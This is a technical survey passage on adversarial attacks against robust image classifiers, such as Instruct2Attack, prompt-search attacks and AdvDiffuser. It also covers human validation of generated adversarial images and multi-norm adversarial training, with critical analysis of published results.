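An image-editing diffusion model removes noise in steps, like the models that generated extra training pictures, but an input picture and a written instruction influence every step. Instruct2Attack uses InstructPix2Pix, a published editing model, without changing its weights. The model works on a compressed version of the picture, which has 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers instead of the 196,608 colour values of a 256 × 256 picture. A decoder turns the result back into a picture.

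At each of 20 steps, the model makes three predictions for every one of the 4,096 numbers. One prediction, e₀, ignores both inputs. Another, e₁, uses the original picture, and e₂ uses the picture and the instruction. Instruct2Attack combines them as

e = e₀ + 1.5 × α × (e₁ − e₀) + 7.5 × β × (e₂ − e₁).

The α term pulls the result towards the original picture, and the β term pulls it towards the instruction. In ordinary editing, α and β are both 1. The attacker may set each of them anywhere between 0 and 1 at each of the 4,096 positions, for a total of 8,192 adjustable values.

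If the three predictions at one position are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, ordinary editing gives 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.55. Scaling the last two terms by α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.65. The attacker controls only how strongly the original image and the instruction count at each position, and never edits pixels directly.

The attack also has to keep the result similar to the original. It measures similarity with LPIPS, a distance between images computed from a neural network's internal features (here AlexNet's) and meant to follow human perception. The limit is 0.3. The search for the settings resembles PGD:

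1. Set every α and β to 1 and draw the starting noise, which then stays the same throughout.
2. Run all 20 steps, decode the picture and show it to the classifier.
3. Stop if the classifier gets it wrong and its LPIPS distance from the original is at most 0.3.
4. Otherwise, compute the classifier's loss and subtract 100 times any excess over the LPIPS limit.
5. Move each setting by 0.1 in the direction that raises this total, and keep it between 0 and 1.
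6. Repeat from step 2, up to 200 times.

If the final picture still exceeds the limit, the attack turns off the instruction and pulls the picture more strongly toward the original until it is within the limit. It then restores as much of the instruction as the limit allows.

### Results on robust models

Liu, Wei and colleagues used RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet pictures and gave the attack full access to each classifier. They paired each picture with five instructions. Four were the same for every picture: "make it in snow", "make it at night", "make it a sketch painting" and "make it a vintage photo". GPT-4 wrote the fifth from a caption of the picture, given 50 human-written examples and an instruction not to change the object's category. For a picture of two dogs in a tub, it wrote an instruction to fill the tub with water.

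The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of the undefended version of the same network under Instruct2Attack. The robust ResNet-50 comes from Salman and colleagues.

| Robust model | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Instruct2Attack | Undefended, Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (ARES) | 78.92 | 59.56 | 4.98 | 8.40 |
| ConvNeXt-L (ARES) | 78.02 | 58.48 | 4.95 | 9.32 |
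| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 77.00 | 57.70 | 4.91 | – |
| Swin-B (ARES) | 76.16 | 56.16 | 3.47 | 8.81 |
| ConvNeXt-B (ARES) | 76.02 | 55.82 | 4.12 | 8.93 |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 75.90 | 56.14 | 3.62 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 64.02 | 34.96 | 1.42 | 2.11 |

No robust model reaches 5% accuracy. The ConvStem, which helped smaller models against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, makes no useful difference here. The gap between Swin-L and ResNet-50 shrinks from 25 points under AutoAttack to less than four.

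These figures are averages over the five instructions, so they make the classifiers look more robust than a worst-case measure would. AutoAttack counts a classifier as fooled on an image if any one of its attacks succeeds. By that rule, Swin-L's accuracy would be at most 3.56%, its score under the most damaging instruction. On the other hand, any wrong label counts as a successful attack, so mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as much as mistaking a dog for a bus.

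### The search causes the failures, not the snow

A classifier might fail on these pictures simply because it has seen few snowy or night-time scenes. Liu, Wei and colleagues tested this with a control experiment on 500 pictures, using the instruction "make it in snow" and switching parts of the search on and off. All the classifiers were undefended. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
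|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4 | 84.0 | 82.4 |
| Edited, no search | 71.6 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| Edited, search over β only | 30.4 | 51.6 | 54.2 |
| Edited, search over α only | 25.4 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| Edited, search over both | 2.0 | 13.4 | 8.8 |

Adding snow without a search doesn't reduce Swin-L's accuracy and reduces ResNet-50's by about six points. The search causes nearly all of the accuracy loss. Changing α reduces accuracy more than changing the other kind of setting does. Lowering α lets the image differ more from the original, an effect not directly related to snow.

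This fits poorly with the conclusion of Liu, Wei and colleagues, who believe the failures reflect biases in the training data, where combinations such as a familiar object at night or in snow are less common. If that were the main reason, the plain snow edits should already have caused many errors. The choice of instruction should also matter a lot, but it makes little difference. The robust Swin-L scores 5.90% with snow, 4.98% at night, 3.56% as a sketch, 3.62% as a vintage photo and 6.84% with GPT-4's instructions, which vary by picture.

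The paper's appendix supports this with a comparison to the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), which uses no text and no diffusion model. LPA changes pixels to raise the classifier's loss, subject only to a limit on LPIPS. With that limit also set to 0.3, it reduced accuracy to 1.40% for the robust Swin-L, 2.26% for the robust ConvNeXt-L and 0.18% for the version with a ConvStem. An attacker with full access therefore does slightly better without an instruction, because the editing model restricts the attacker to changes that look more natural.

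The control includes no adversarially trained model, which is an important gap. We don't know how well the robust Swin-L recognises pictures with ordinary snow, added without a search. Its accuracy on them could be well below the 78.92% it has on unaltered pictures, in which case part of its collapse would come from the edit itself. Editing each picture once and testing the robust classifiers on the results would settle this, and would take little compute because it needs no search.

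### An LPIPS limit of 0.3 allows much larger changes

The two accuracies for Swin-L, 59.56% and 4.98%, come from very different threat models. An LPIPS limit of 0.3 permits far larger changes than AutoAttack's ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Liu, Wei and colleagues chose 0.3 partly because ordinary edits, made without any search, are on average 0.29 from their originals, so the limit is about the size of a complete edit. For example, turning a bright sky with a pixel value of 200 into a night sky with a value of 40 changes pixels across much of the picture by 160, which is 40 times the ℓ∞ limit.

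Adversarial training at 4/255 didn't expose the network to changes of this kind. The result shows that robustness to tiny changes gives almost no protection against an attacker who is allowed to redraw the picture this much. It doesn't contradict the robustness that AutoAttack measured, or show that text-steered attacks are stronger than pixel attacks of the same size.

Results for what happens in between are missing. Liu, Wei and colleagues varied the limit only for an undefended ResNet-18, again with 500 pictures and the snow instruction. That network had 69.6% accuracy on the original pictures and 64.0% on plain snow edits. FID rises as the limit loosens, meaning the pictures look less realistic.

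| LPIPS limit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 15.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| FID | 34.71 | 44.03 | 56.72 | 73.35 | 82.28 |

Even at a limit of 0.1, about a third of the distance of a normal edit, the undefended network fails on most pictures. A robust network might do much better at that limit, because robust models kept most of their accuracy under faint fog and snow that sharply reduced the accuracy of undefended ones. At 0.3 both kinds of model are so close to zero accuracy that comparing them can reveal little benefit from adversarial training. A developer would learn much more from tests of the robust Swin-L at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 than from the single figure of 4.98%.

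A looser limit also makes the edit more likely to damage the object. If it does, the classifier's new answer may not be a mistake. Liu, Wei and colleagues found that the edits themselves could fail at high limits.

### Why undefended models do slightly better

Undefended Swin and ConvNeXt networks beat the robust versions by three to five points under Instruct2Attack. Liu, Wei and colleagues argue that this is because their attack produces fairly natural images, and adversarial training makes networks worse on natural images, as the lower clean accuracy of robust networks shows.

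Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap between the two Swin-L models. The undefended Swin-L gets 85.06% of unaltered pictures right and 8.40% after the attack, so 9.9% of its correct answers survive. If the same share survived for the robust Swin-L, it would score 7.8%, but it scores 4.98%. The table repeats this calculation for the other large models, with all figures in per cent.

| Network | Undefended | Robust, if the same share survived | Robust, measured |
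|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 8.40 | 7.8 | 4.98 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 9.32 | 8.7 | 4.95 |
| Swin-B | 8.81 | 8.2 | 3.47 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 8.93 | 8.1 | 4.12 |

Lower clean accuracy accounts for 0.6 to 0.8 points of each gap, or less than a fifth. A broader form of the explanation could still hold if robust networks are especially weak on unusual but natural pictures. The robust ConvNeXt-B's poor results on difficult photographs give this some support. But the same network beat the undefended one on sketches, yet did worse under the instruction "make it a sketch painting", with 3.00% against 6.02%. This comparison doesn't favour the explanation, though it is only a rough test because the two kinds of sketch are not the same.

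The pattern has exceptions. A robust ResNet-50 from Engstrom and colleagues scores 2.52%, slightly more than the undefended network's 2.11%, although its clean accuracy is 14 points lower. Under LPA, which has the same nominal limit but can change any pixel, the robust Swin-L scores higher, with 1.40% against 0.00%.

The undefended networks do better only when the attack has to go through the editing model, so the reason may lie in the search. A robust network's loss tends to change more smoothly as the picture changes, so its gradient may be a better guide for the attack after passing back through the decoder and 20 denoising steps. Alternatively, the editing model may easily change broad shapes, on which robust networks depend more, but have poor control over the fine detail that fools undefended ones. Nobody has tested either idea. A good first step would be a longer search with several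 random starts, which should shrink the undefended networks' lead if they are merely harder to search.

### Transferred attacks

Full access to the target network is a strong assumption. Liu, Wei and colleagues also made edited pictures using one network and tested the others on them. They did this separately within a group of six undefended networks and a group of six robust ones (the ARES models and two ResNets). The table gives average accuracies in per cent and includes StAdv, the warping attack, for comparison.

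| Group | No attack | StAdv, transferred | Instruct2Attack, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.0 | 54.71 | 57.15 |
| Adversarially trained | 71.0 | 60.75 | 39.90 |

Warps made on another model and Instruct2Attack do about equal damage to undefended networks. Among robust networks, the warps lower accuracy by only ten points, while Instruct2Attack lowers it by 31, so the editing model seems to help the attacker there. LPA was stronger than Instruct2Attack with full access to the classifier, but its transferred images left the robust group at about 54.8% accuracy, roughly 15 points higher than Instruct2Attack did.

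A plausible reason is that LPA can exploit peculiarities of one network, while an edit has to change features that an image generator can draw, such as outlines, textures and lighting. Other networks are more likely to use these features too. Robust networks may have even more in common, since they rely less on fine detail.

The paper's most striking transfer figure overstates the attack's effect. Pictures made on the robust Swin-L left the robust ResNet-18 with 17.42% accuracy, which Liu, Wei and colleagues describe as a black-box success rate of 82.58%. But that ResNet-18 misclassifies 47% of unaltered pictures, so the attack added about 35 points to its error rate. Some of that increase may come from the edit itself rather than the search, but there is no measurement of how the robust networks handle edits made without a search.

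Since the tests transferred attacks only between networks in the same group, they can't separate two possible causes. Robust networks might be good sources of transferred attacks, or they might be easy targets for them. A separate comparison of 36 models, from December 2025, found that adversarially trained models are better sources of transferred attacks than ordinary ones. If this also holds for edited pictures, publishing a robust classifier's weights could help attackers. Anyone can download the ARES models from RobustBench, for example, and use them to prepare attacks on a private system. It is still unknown how well a robust target would resist edited pictures made on an undefended source, which an attacker without a robust model would have to use.

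### Searching for the prompt

Instruct2Attack keeps the text fixed and searches for a way to carry it out. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead searched for the words of a prompt and had an unmodified text-to-image model generate the picture. This attack doesn't start from an original picture, so there is no limit on how far the result may differ from one.

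They worked mainly with Midjourney, a commercial service that gives users pictures but no gradients. Their prompts follow a template with slots for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the angle of view. The animal itself stays fixed. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and recombination, fills in the slots. It starts with 20 random prompts and gives each one the score

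share of its pictures that the classifier gets wrong + 0.1 × similarity to the intended animal.

CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, measures the similarity. Prompts with high scores are more likely to become parents, and each new prompt takes each word from one of its two parents, with a 1% chance of a random replacement. After each round, the algorithm removes two of the worst prompt's words from the vocabulary, which cut the number of queries from 201 to 127 in a test. The search ends after eight rounds.

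The similarity term has little weight in the score. It adds at most 0.1, while one more misclassified picture adds 0.125, because each prompt has eight pictures. But the term still mattered in practice. When ten volunteers rated how clearly the pictures showed the intended animal, the average was 8.1 out of 10 with the term and 3.3 without it.

An ordinary ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet misclassified 84.7% of the pictures produced by the search, averaged over ten animals. It misclassified 4.1% when the prompt simply asked for a picture of the animal, and 36.5% when random words filled the search's template. Random words work this well because the template allows strange scenes. Among the most successful prompts, 61% asked for green animals, 53% for stretching animals and 38% for animals wearing clothes, and 46% set the scene in fog.

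Some of these weaknesses extend to real photographs. Zhu and colleagues searched Google for photographs that matched the successful words, such as a stretching cat or a horse in fog. The classifier got 42% of these 50 photographs wrong, compared with 14% of photographs found with random words. This is better evidence of gaps in the training data than anything in Instruct2Attack, because nobody optimised these photographs against the classifier.

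Zhu and colleagues did test adversarially trained models, a Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L. They made 100 pictures to fool each of three classifiers and tested them on all the other classifiers. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each classifier misclassified.

| Pictures made against | ResNet | ViT | Robust Swin-L | Robust ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 97 | 91 | 88 | 91 |
| ViT | 84 | 95 | 92 | 88 |
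| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 79 | 88 | 80 | 77 |

The robust models show no sign of an advantage. Pictures made against ResNet fooled nine other ordinary classifiers between 86% and 92% of the time, and fooled the two robust models at rates within that range. The search succeeded less often (77%) when it ran on the robust ConvNeXt-L itself. This was probably because it missed prompts that would have worked better, not because the network was resistant, since the same network got 91% of the ResNet pictures wrong.

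The experiment is still weak evidence about adversarial training. It includes no undefended Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L, so it can't show what the training changed. Zhu and colleagues cite the papers that introduced the two architectures rather than a robust training recipe. They also fine-tuned their classifiers on a set of ten animals, which may have removed much of the robustness if they used ordinary training. An AutoAttack score for the fine-tuned models would have shown how much robustness remained.

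Even with these doubts, the result is what we would expect, because a green horse in a jacket lies far outside the small changes that adversarial training covers, and the min-max objective doesn't constrain the network's output there.

### Generating a picture together with its control

In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (NeurIPS 2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues also start from text alone, but they alter how the image is generated instead of changing the prompt. They argue that changing only the prompt limits an attacker to what the models involved already understand. For example, a search that uses CLIP to check its images may be unable to find images that CLIP itself misinterprets.

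Midway through generation, the picture is still mostly noise, so a classifier's gradient on it is a poor guide for the attack. Computing the gradient through all the remaining steps takes a lot of computation and can exploit flaws in the generator. Hu and colleagues instead jump from the current noisy state to a rough version of the finished picture in at most four large steps. They run the classifier on this version, adjust the noisy state to make the rough picture more misleading, and then take one normal small step. With a ViT as the source network, this method with four large steps lowered average accuracy on six classifiers from 43.1% to 27.7%.

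Their evaluation fixes two of the weaknesses in Instruct2Attack's. For every adversarial picture, they also generate a twin from the same starting point without the attack, and keep the two close throughout. An attack can count as successful only if the classifier recognises the twin, so mistakes caused by a strange prompt or a badly drawn object are not credited to the attack. If the classifier recognises 80 of 100 twins but fails on the adversarial versions of 40 of those, the success rate is 40/80, or 50%.

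They also ran a stricter test, in which an attack succeeds only if the classifier picks a label outside the image's general category. Labelling a great white shark as a tiger shark is an error on ImageNet, but it doesn't count here because both are sharks. With a ConvNeXt-T as the source, average accuracy across the six classifiers, including the source, was 9.1% with exact labels and 28.6% with general categories. The attack's success rate, measured against the twins, fell from 75.8% to 57.4%. Scoring Instruct2Attack the same way might noticeably raise the robust Swin-L's accuracy from 4.98%.

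The average LPIPS distance between the twins was about 0.036 in both tests. This is probably a much smaller change than Instruct2Attack makes, though the two papers may not scale LPIPS exactly the same way. SD-NAE, an older method that adjusts the numerical encoding of the prompt, had a distance of 0.458 with the same source and still left accuracy at 22.4% on exact labels. Hu and colleagues suspect that its success comes partly from changing what the picture shows.

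The method also works for three-dimensional objects, which the classifier labels from a video showing them from all sides. It lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on these objects from 21.5% to 2.8%. This result is hard to interpret because the classifier could barely recognise the generated objects even before the attack.

None of the six classifiers had any adversarial training. As defences, Hu and colleagues tried JPEG compression, which blurs away some fine detail, and DiffPure, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model before classification. Against JPEG compression, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the network it was made for. We can't infer from either defence how an adversarially trained Swin or ConvNeXt would do. That question is more interesting here than at an LPIPS limit of 0.3, because adversarial training might protect against changes this small.

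As of October 2026, no published test seems to have applied Instruct2Attack or Hu and colleagues' method to the stronger robust models that have appeared since 2023. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 would be the most informative model to test, because its web training pictures must include many sketches, old photographs and snowy scenes. If its accuracy also collapsed, a lack of varied training pictures would be very unlikely to be the reason.

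## Generated images and human judgement

Instruct2Attack reports 4.98% accuracy for the robust Swin-L, assuming that every edited picture still shows the labelled object. If an edited picture of a lion no longer looks like a lion to people, it isn't an adversarial example. Researchers can usually take the label for granted after a small ℓp change, but for pictures from a generative model they need evidence that the label still applies.

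### Why a small norm usually protects the label

Drawing another animal over a plain background takes changes many times larger than 4/255, so an attacker held to that limit can't replace the object.

Whether a limited change can alter what people see depends on the picture as well as the limit. Turning 25 pixels from black to white leaves a speck in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, but it could add the bar that turns a 1 into a 7 in a 28 × 28 picture of a handwritten digit. People can also misread small or ambiguous pictures after an attack, as Bartoldson and colleagues' raters did with some CIFAR-10 pictures at a limit of 8/255.

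A diffusion model can redraw the object in a picture, and a limit on perceptual distance does not rule this out. Suppose the distance is the average difference over the whole picture. Repainting a sky that fills 80% of the picture, with a local difference of 0.3, gives a distance of 0.24. Replacing a bird that fills 5% of it with another species, with a local difference of 1, gives 0.05. The harmless edit has the larger distance, and a limit of 0.3 allows both.

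An editing instruction can also make the original label incomplete. For a picture of a baby's crib, Liu, Wei and colleagues used an instruction generated by GPT-4 to add a teddy bear. "Teddy" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a classifier that output "teddy" would correctly name an object in the edited picture, but the attack would still count as a success.

### What the usual checks miss

Papers on generative attacks use several kinds of evidence that their pictures are still valid.

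| Check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Difference between the features that a network computes from two pictures | A small change that alters what the object is |
| SSIM | Agreement in local brightness, contrast and structure (1 for identical pictures) | The same, if most of the picture stays as it was |
| FID | Difference between the statistics of two sets of pictures | Whether any particular picture kept its object |
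| CLIP similarity | How well a picture fits a caption such as "a photo of a cat" | Errors that CLIP itself makes |
| Ratings of realism | Whether people take the picture for a genuine photograph | Whether a realistic object is still the original one |
| Human labelling | What people think the picture shows | Little, if several people label each picture and also label unaltered ones |

FID is the least informative about labels. If an attack swapped all the lion images in a dataset with all the ship images, the dataset would contain the same pictures and FID would be 0, even though every lion and ship label would be wrong.

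According to *How Real Is Real?* (2024), few papers on unrestricted attacks, which have no norm limit, include tests with people, and none of those tests gives statistically significant results. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared six such attacks, three colour-based and three diffusion-based, using 346 participants and published more than 34,000 ratings. None of the attacks produced imperceptible changes. The AI model GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from only four of the six, so it can't replace human raters.

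These ratings measure whether a picture looks real, not whether it still matches its label. A picture labelled "lion" could look fake because the lion is purple, or look real but show a tiger.

For prompt-based attacks, neither Liu, Wei and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report the share of pictures that people still put in the original class. Liu, Wei and colleagues rely on the LPIPS limit, FID and an instruction telling GPT-4 not to change the object's category. Zhu and colleagues' volunteers rated how clearly the pictures showed the animal, giving an average of 8.1 out of 10, but the share can't be calculated from an average. All the pictures might have scored about 8, or 79% might have scored 10 and the rest 1. The volunteers also saw pictures from a separate run, which stopped once its success rate passed 70%.

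Checking whether people still recognise the original object in edited pictures could change the results considerably. Suppose a classifier gets 5 of 100 edited pictures right, and people recognise the original object in only 50, including those 5. Excluding the other 50 as invalid raises accuracy from 5% to 10%, which is still low. Counting them as failed attacks, because the attacker didn't produce a valid picture, raises it to as much as 55%. A paper therefore needs to report both the share of valid pictures and how it counts the invalid ones.

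### AdvDiffuser

At the ICCV conference in 2023, Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser*, presented an attack that uses a diffusion model without written instructions. It alters a photograph as follows:

1. Use Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions a classifier relies on for a class, to make a mask with values from 0 to 1.
2. Start from random noise and let the diffusion model remove a little of it, with the photograph's true class as its target.
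3. Take up to 25 PGD steps against the classifier within a small ℓ2 limit, and stop early if it gives a wrong answer.
4. Blend the result with the original photograph, to which the attack has added a matching amount of noise. Where the mask is 0.9, the blend is nine parts original to one part attacked picture.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left, which takes 400 rounds on ImageNet.

The repeated denoising removes obvious adversarial noise but leaves changes that look more like natural variation. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three adversarially trained networks, and includes results for GA-PGD, which is from a family of attacks that won a 2021 competition. The ℓ∞ figures are from RobustBench, and the other attacks ran on a different set of 1,000 pictures.

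| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | AdvDiffuser | GA-PGD | LPIPS, AdvDiffuser | LPIPS, GA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 (Salman) | 38.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | 34.9 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 29.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

Chen and colleagues claim success rates near 100% against the most robust models on RobustBench. The claim holds for these ImageNet networks, but on CIFAR-10 the three leading ℓ2-trained models kept 9.8% to 11.8% accuracy, so the success rate was closer to 90%. Chen and colleagues label these figures success rates in their table, but they must be remaining accuracies, since the figure for the undefended network is 0.27. They describe the two networks from Salman and colleagues as the most robust convolutional networks on the leaderboard, but they tested no robust Swin or ConvNeXt. The ARES Swin-L scores 21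 points higher under AutoAttack than the better of the two networks.

They cite the mask, the LPIPS, SSIM and FID scores, and printed examples as evidence that the images kept their original labels, but they report no human labelling.

The mask is weaker protection than it seems, because it comes from the classifier under attack. If that classifier recognises container ships partly by the water around them, the mask protects the water and leaves parts of the ship open to change. An outline of the object made without that classifier would be safer.

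Other evidence suggests that most of the photographs altered by AdvDiffuser probably still show the original object, even though individual colour values change by more than under the rival attacks. The average LPIPS distance of 0.05 is a sixth of the limit in Instruct2Attack, and SSIM is 0.97 or 0.98. The diffusion model is also guided towards the true class at every step, which should move the picture back towards that class. If the original objects do remain, AdvDiffuser is better evidence of a real weakness in robust networks than Instruct2Attack, but a few hundred human labels would have made the case much stronger.

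AdvDiffuser can also generate pictures from scratch, but the evidence for these attacks is poor. Chen and colleagues generated female faces and reported that 99.1% of the attacks fooled a robust gender classifier. These faces have no original photograph, so their only label is the class the generator was supposed to draw. If it drew an ambiguous face, the test could not distinguish the generator's error from the classifier's.

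### Pictures on which two robust classifiers disagree

Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people supply the label. They made pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked people which classifier was right. The classifiers were the ARES versions of ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

The pictures came from BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers and a class into a picture. For each picture, the researchers assigned a different class to each of two classifiers, such as "lion" to one and "container ship" to the other. They then searched for generator inputs that minimised

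−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(container ship),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the total is 0.33. If they are 0.99 and 0.1, it is 2.31, so one very confident classifier can't make up for an unconvinced one.

The search adjusted 130 numbers. Of these, 128 were the generator's random input, which the researchers kept to a typical size so that the generator worked much as it had in training. The other two set the mixture of the two classes. In each of up to 500 rounds, the search tried 22 candidates and moved towards the better ones. It used no gradients, so misleading gradients can't have affected it.

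The eight classes form 56 ordered pairs, and the four classifiers form six pairs. With three pictures for each combination, there were 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, giving ten judgements per picture and 10,080 in all. For each picture, participants chose one of the two classes and marked the choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

The table shows how often each classifier matched individual participants on the pictures made to target it. The last column takes confidence into account, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The AutoAttack figures are for perturbations of up to 4/255 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

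| Classifier | AutoAttack (%) | Match with people (%) | Confidence-weighted match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2 | 51.3 | 0.102 |
| ViT-B | 49.7 | 48.6 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 50.8 | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 49.3 | 0.074 |

All four classifiers matched participants' choices at chance level. The majority vote of the other participants matched a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Only the two convolutional networks had a confidence-weighted match reliably above zero, and both matches were weak.

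Participants had to choose one of two classes even if a picture resembled neither, but the classifiers also disagreed with them about pictures that people could judge. When all ten participants agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When a participant was certain, the classifiers matched that person's answer 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority of the other participants matched it at least 92.6% of the time.

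### What selecting for disagreement does to the figures

Part of this result follows from the design, which forces the four classifiers' match rates to average 50%, however good or bad the classifiers are. The two classifiers targeted by each picture give opposite answers, and a participant must agree with exactly one of them, so their match rates on that picture add up to 100%. Each classifier is targeted by the same number of pictures, so all four count equally in the average.

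In the experiment, people agreed with each of the four classifiers about equally often. Reznik and colleagues simulated what would have happened if one classifier had the same category preferences as people. They generated the simulated human answers from that classifier's predictions, adding enough random variation to match the real participants. That classifier then scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the pictures that targeted it, which would lower the average of the other three to about 38%.

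The search looked for the rare pictures on which two good classifiers confidently disagree, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that Swin-L guesses when given a picture of a lion. The score also doesn't measure how common these disagreements are.

Classifiers that the search did not target give a fairer comparison. Each of the four classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures made with the other three. Seventeen other robust models from RobustBench, which were not used to make any of the pictures, averaged 67.3%, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two participants who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time.

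That 81.3% is the right comparison for a single model because it compares one participant with another. A majority vote agrees with individuals more often because it averages out their quirks. For example, if each person gives the usual answer 90% of the time, two people agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pictures, while a majority vote that reliably gives the usual answer agrees with each of them on 90%.

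The 14-point gap between models and people is well outside the margin of error, but it would probably be smaller on pictures chosen at random. Every picture comes from a disagreement between robust classifiers, and the 17 models had similar training, so they may share some weaknesses. Nobody can search in the same way for pictures that fool a particular person.

Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree more closely with people, and neither did larger models or those with higher clean accuracy. With so few models, all highly ranked, a modest relation could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that a few more points on RobustBench would bring a model's categories closer to ours.

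### Are robust models still more human than undefended ones?

Reznik and colleagues tested no undefended classifier, so their study can't show whether adversarial training moves a network's judgements closer to people's or further away. An undefended Swin-L might have scored below 67.3% on the same pictures. The study does show that robustness at 4/255 isn't enough to make a classifier categorise images as people do.

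Earlier work reviewed by Reznik and colleagues suggests that adversarial training helps. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte made similar pictures for classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. When a robust classifier and an undefended one gave different labels, people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust classifiers gave different labels, people often couldn't recognise the picture, because the search changed pixels directly. Using BigGAN fixed this problem for the new study.

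Other evidence comes from pictures that researchers optimise to change a network's output or internal features. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found in 2023 that pictures optimised using adversarially trained networks also affect what people see. Prince and colleagues reported in 2026 that such pictures control activity in the primate visual cortex more strongly than pictures designed with ordinary networks.

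These findings are compatible with the new study. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fine detail that people don't notice, but it doesn't directly teach the network how to classify images that are very unlike photographs. On those images, the network may distinguish "lion" from "container ship" in a way that no person would.

The shared features also make human label checks more important for robust models. An attacker can fool an undefended network by changing details that people ignore, but fooling a robust one more often requires changing features that people also use. At the same LPIPS limit, the images that fool the robust Swin-L may therefore have lost their original class more often than those that fool the undefended one. Asking people to label both sets would show how much of the undefended models' small lead under Instruct2Attack comes from this difference.

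## Training and defences for attacks not known in advance

Most of the robust classifiers described so far were trained only against small ℓ∞ changes. Developers can try to widen this protection by training against changes limited by several norms, changes limited by a measure meant to follow human perception, or edits such as colour shifts. They can also leave the classifier unchanged and clean each picture before it is classified. Training on more kinds of change helps against those kinds, but there is much less evidence that it helps against others.

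### Training on several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, adapted adversarial training to a list of attacks. They run every attack on the list against each training picture. Their worst-case strategy trains only on the altered picture with the highest loss, while their average strategy trains on all of them. If three attacks produce losses of 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0, the worst-case strategy uses only the third altered picture, and the average strategy lowers the mean loss, which is 1.13. The worst-case strategy is closer to the real threat because an attacker can choose a different kind of change for each picture.

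They also proved that a classifier sometimes cannot be robust to two attacks at once. Their proof uses Tsipras and colleagues' model, in which one reliable feature matches the label 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features average 0.03 in the direction of the label. It considers an ℓ1 attacker, who can make changes that add up to 2, enough to flip the reliable feature, and an ℓ∞ attacker, who can move every feature by 0.06, enough to reverse the weak ones.

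Suppose the ℓ1 attacker flips the reliable feature in examples of class +1, and the ℓ∞ attacker adds 0.06 to every weak feature in examples of class −1. In both groups, the reliable feature is now −1 in 95% of examples and the weak features average +0.03. A classifier can't distinguish the groups, so it can gain accuracy on one only by losing the same amount on the other. Averaged over the two attacks, it does no better than guessing.

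Robustness to ℓ∞ changes similarly conflicts with robustness to small shifts of the image. Shifting an image by up to three pixels in each direction can put the reliable feature in any of 49 positions, hidden among the weak features. A classifier that ignores those positions is safe from the shift, but it must rely on features that an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse.

The trade-off is less extreme on real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 to resist both ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and a second attack, either ℓ1 changes of about 7.8 or rotations and shifts. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test pictures when the attacker may choose either of the two attacks for each picture. The last row gives the most that one network could achieve without a trade-off, which is the lower of the two accuracies that separately trained networks reach against the attacks they were trained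 on.

| Training | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other attack only | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Both, average | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Both, worst case | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| No trade-off | 66.2 | 71.0 |

Joint training gets within about five points of the best possible result in both cases. The jointly trained networks classified all their training pictures correctly, so part of the gap is due to overfitting. Extra generated pictures, which later helped ℓ∞ training a lot, might therefore narrow the gap.

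Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black corners, so a simple program could send pictures with black corners to a rotation-trained network and all others to an ℓ∞-trained one. Tramèr and Boneh reason that this would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks. Their network trained on both attacks fell short of that accuracy, which they take as a possible sign of a limitation in adversarial training itself.

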